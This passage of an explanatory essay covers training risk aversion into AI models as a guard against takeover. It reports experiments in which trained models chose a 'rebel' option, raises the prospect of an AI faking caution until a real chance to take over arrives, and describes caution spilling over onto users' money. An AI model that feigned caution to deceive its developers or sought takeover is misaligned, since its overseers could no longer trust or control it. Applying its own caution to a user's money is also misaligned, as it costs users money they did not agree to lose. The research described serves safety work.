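An intelligent AI might also abandon its caution if it accepts the argument for risk neutrality over a long series of gambles, especially if it has many copies that face similar choices. Constant absolute risk aversion blocks this argument, because an agent with this attitude that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects all of them taken together. This is useful in a safeguard but harmful in an agent that books a company's travel. If that agent's certainty equivalent for Fare B is $420, it would choose Fare A for all 10,000 of the company's bookings and give up the $500,000 saving.

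The most serious doubt is whether caution learned on small gambles would carry over to very large ones. Developers can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world, and an AI that already had other plans might fake caution until such a chance came. Forethought replies that risk aversion is simple and quick to learn, so training might instil it before an AI can deceive anyone. Forethought calls most predictions about how large training runs turn out speculative, and this one is too, but developers can at least test whether an AI stays cautious when the stakes rise sharply.

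### From small gambles to enormous ones

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues ran such a test on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They trained it to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then offered it hypothetical choices between a "cooperate" option, with a higher chance of a modest sum, and a "rebel" option, with a lower chance of an astronomically large one.

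| Training method | How it works | Cooperative choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Activation steering | Adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals while it runs | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation | Trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains on worked examples of the right answer | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, with some examples in which the best options tie | about 70% |

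The caution carried over, at least in part, across 98 orders of magnitude, and the researchers saw similar effects in other small models. This is better than one might have feared but, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, still far from safe. A model that cooperated in 70% of independent opportunities would have about a 3% chance of cooperating in ten in a row. To have a 99% chance of cooperating in 1,000 in a row, it would need to cooperate 99.999% of the time. The prizes were also imaginary, so the result provides little evidence about how an AI would act if it believed its chance was real.

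Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach models a general character rather than a type of answer. They wrote short constitutions in the first person that described the model as, for example, "risk-averse, not timid" and included the formula for constant absolute risk aversion. They put the constitution in the prompt of one copy of each model, then trained another copy to respond the same way without the prompt. The training situations were open-ended and were never menus with stated probabilities.

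Both Gemma models learned almost all of the prompted behaviour, while the two Qwen models learned much less of it. When the researchers changed the format, for instance by hiding the choice inside a larger task, the best character-trained Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, against 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on menus of gambles. On Gemma, the menu-trained versions did as well as the character-trained ones or better. The 90% and 95% come from the best of twelve constitutions, so a developer who wrote just one should expect lower accuracy.

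Two side effects matter for Forethought's plan. The largest Gemma model became too cautious and rejected every favourable gamble in a set designed to test its exact degree of risk aversion. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. If that holds for more capable AIs, promises to pay in five years will be worth less to them, and such promises are the main proposal for buying research that nobody can yet check.

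### Keeping the two attitudes apart

An AI that is cautious about its own money shouldn't be equally cautious about its user's. With a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, Fare B is as bad as paying about $592 for certain, so an agent that applied the safeguard to a traveller's money would pay almost that much for a changeable ticket. It would also refuse any coin flip that could lose the traveller $70, whatever the prize. In Dhoot and colleagues' tests, the trained caution did spread to choices about a user's money, though less strongly than to choices about computing time. Their benchmark scores that spread as a success, but in a booking agent it is a defect. Anyone who trains a model this way should therefore rerun the switching-price test afterwards, with a bold user as well as a cautious one.

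Developers can also try to separate the two in writing. Many publish a model spec or constitution, a document that describes how they want their models to behave, and may use it in training. Forethought, citing documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, loosely describes the present aim as following instructions within constraints, and proposes that such documents also prescribe risk aversion in resources. An instruction only to "be careful with resources" would invite the confusion above. The instruction should specify the AI's own resources and add that the user's attitude to risk governs the user's money.

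Irreversible actions need their own rule, because an action can be irreversible without being risky. A non-refundable ticket to a meeting that can't move is irreversible but involves almost no spread of outcomes, while a volatile share that the owner can sell at any moment is risky but reversible. If a document told an agent to avoid whatever it can't undo, the agent would buy changeable tickets at any price and might still hold the share. It is more sensible for the agent to check that the user has authorised any irreversible step, and to apply the user's attitude to risk when the possible outcomes vary.

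The wording of such rules can affect how well a model learns them. For all four models in Dhoot and colleagues' experiments, statements describing the model as a certain kind of agent worked better than procedures for particular situations. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.
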